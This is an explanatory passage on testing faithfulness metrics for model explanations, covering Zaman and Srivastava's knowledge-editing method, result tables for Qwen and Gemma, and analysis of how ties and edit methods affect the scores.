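For one of their metrics, the correct explanation is partly known. A tester pastes a patch into a photograph to change the network's prediction, then checks how well the pixels rated most important match the patch. Methods that produce coarse maps tended to do best on this test, while those that produce fine-grained maps tended to do better on deletion. It isn't clear which result to believe. The network may have reacted to only a few pixels of the patch, and a method that correctly marked only those would get a low score because they cover little of the patch.

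### The same answer for different reasons

Random numbers work as an unfaithful attribution, but an unfaithful written explanation has to make sense, because any metric could reject random text as nonsense. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) produced such explanations with knowledge editing, which changes particular facts that a model uses. For example, they could edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies would answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" would be faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

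They run a metric on one edited model with both explanations. Causal diagnosticity is the share of cases in which the faithful explanation gets the strictly higher score. The four tasks are:

- **Fact-checking:** yes/no questions like the one about Paris.
- **Analogy:** "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to …", with France and Tonga as options. One model has the usual capitals, while the other has some of them changed. Both can choose France, but the second should do so only because Paris is a French city.
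- **Object counting:** how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it stays two if an edit makes the countertop a fruit and the grape a piece of furniture.
- **Multi-hop reasoning:** questions that need several facts, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. Caesar had three children, so the answer stays "yes" whether an edit gives Genghis Khan seven children or eleven.

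The seven metrics were simulatability, the word-insertion test, CC-SHAP and the four tests that tamper with a chain of thought. Zaman and Srivastava ran CC-SHAP both on explanations written after the answer and on chains of thought. Each cell gives the result for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, then for Gemma 2 with 9 billion:

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
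|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.554, 0.540 | 0.345, 0.898 | 0.551, 0.466 | 0.475, 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013, 0.077 | 0.008, 0.007 | 0.011, 0.011 | 0.005, 0.020 |
| Word insertion | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 |
| Early answering | 0.752, 0.416 | 0.501, 0.300 | 0.468, 0.286 | 0.490, 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824, 0.280 | 0.554, 0.551 | 0.432, 0.266 | 0.515, 0.470 |
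| Adding mistakes | 0.493, 0.405 | 0.580, 0.599 | 0.579, 0.417 | 0.440, 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561, 0.563 | 0.561, 0.509 | 0.609, 0.581 | 0.510, 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559, 0.598 | 0.318, 0.939 | 0.539, 0.506 | 0.490, 0.540 |

No metric scored significantly above chance (0.50) in every measurement. Paraphrasing came closest. It scored above 0.50 in all eight measurements, and significantly so in five, but never higher than 0.609. No metric did significantly better than chance on multi-hop reasoning, but that task had only 200 questions, so a metric needed a score of about 0.57 to reach significance. On object counting, which had 1,000 questions, about 0.53 was enough.

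### Ties that count as failures

The zeros for word insertion probably come from ties, which would make them less bad than they look. Zaman and Srivastava had prepared both explanations in advance, so neither was likely to mention the randomly chosen word that the test checks for, and both would get the same result.

Simulatability has a similar problem. It measures whether an explanation helps a second model predict the answer, and the two explanations in each pair support the same answer by design. Asking the second model to predict the answer to a related question, as Mayne and colleagues do, might separate the explanations. A model given the explanation that Berlin is the capital of France would predict a different answer to "Is Berlin the capital of France?" than a model told that London is.

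The four chain-of-thought tests normally produce a yes or no as well, depending on whether the answer changes. For the main results, Zaman and Srivastava instead used the size of the change in the answer's probability. They compared both versions on Qwen:

| Test | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.030 → 0.752 | 0.014 → 0.501 | 0.082 → 0.468 | 0.060 → 0.490 |
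| Filler tokens | 0.008 → 0.824 | 0.004 → 0.554 | 0.047 → 0.432 | 0.050 → 0.515 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.074 → 0.493 | 0.082 → 0.580 | 0.150 → 0.579 | 0.085 → 0.440 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.278 → 0.561 | 0.025 → 0.561 | 0.186 → 0.609 | 0.050 → 0.510 |

In the filler-token test on fact-checking, replacing an explanation with dots rarely changed the answer, so nearly all pairs tied and the score was 0.008. When the test used probabilities instead of changes in the answer, the score was 0.824. The first score was therefore low because the test could rarely tell the explanations in a pair apart, not because it ranked unfaithful explanations higher.

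But breaking ties raises diagnosticity even if the new scores are meaningless, because random scores without ties would reach 0.50. The 16 averages rise from 0.08 to 0.55 overall, so random scores would have produced most of the improvement. The fact-checking result is one of the few well above 0.50.

Yes-or-no metrics can still be useful for comparing methods over a whole dataset. Zhou and Shah's flip rates clearly separate LIME from random words, even though most individual pairs would tie. The phi-CCT can also work without probabilities because it is a correlation over many insertions and doesn't have to resolve each pair.

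Repeating a yes-or-no test at many cut-offs also gives finer scores without using probabilities. Sun checks whether the prediction changes after removing the top *k* parts of the input, then averages over all values of *k*. The fraction of words removed before the prediction flips is also a graded score. In the comparison by Chan and colleagues, it ranked the faithful explanation higher 64 to 68% of the time, while the single-word flip metric did so only about 10% of the time.

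### How much depends on the edits

The high score for the filler-token test didn't hold up when Zaman and Srivastava changed the set-up. These are the fact-checking results for that test and for paraphrasing, both scored with probabilities:

| Set-up | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, main experiment | 0.824 | 0.561 |
| Gemma 9B, main experiment | 0.280 | 0.563 |
| Qwen 7B, facts edited in the network's weights | 0.459 | 0.478 |
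| Qwen 7B, explanations written by the model | 0.475 | 0.565 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.299 | 0.509 |
| Qwen 72B, instruction-tuned | 0.442 | 0.754 |

In the main experiment, the "edit" was a new fact placed in the prompt with an instruction to use it, so the two edited models were the same network with different prompts. Zaman and Srivastava report that changing the weights instead gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.91 on fact-checking. But that correlation depends on simulatability and word insertion, which are near zero under both editing methods. The correlation over the other six measurements is about −0.4.

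Most of the experiments also used prepared explanations, which state the edited fact plainly. On the analogy and counting tasks, explanations written by the model often did not mention the edit. In those cases, the supposedly faithful explanation may have been no more faithful than the other one.

The researchers checked whether the edits had worked by measuring how predictable each explanation was to the edited model, since the faithful one should be more predictable. It was for nearly all fact-checking pairs but for less than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the new capitals conflicted with well-known facts. If a model still treats Paris as the capital of France, an explanation that says so may be faithful. CC-SHAP's scores on the analogy task, above 0.89 on Gemma and below 0.35 on Qwen, are therefore hard to interpret. The check is also indirect, since an explanation can be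 predictable because it repeats the prompt or a familiar fact, even if the model didn't use it to answer.

The metrics didn't consistently improve with model size. In Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, the result for paraphrasing rose from 0.741 to 0.847 and 0.936 on object counting, but fell from 0.711 to 0.582 and 0.396 on analogies. The result for the filler-token test fell from 0.330 to 0.195 and 0.084 on object counting. Ties can't easily explain a result of 0.084 when scores are based on probabilities, so the test seems to have ranked the unfaithful explanation above the faithful one almost every time.

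One possible reason is that an explanation that contradicts the facts in the prompt makes the model's answer less stable. Replacing the explanation with dots would then change the answer's probability a lot, which counts as a sign of faithfulness in the filler-token test. Rewording it would also change the probability, but in the paraphrasing test that counts as a sign of unfaithfulness. The same instability could therefore produce opposite results on the two tests, without either test measuring whether the model used the explanation to reach its answer.
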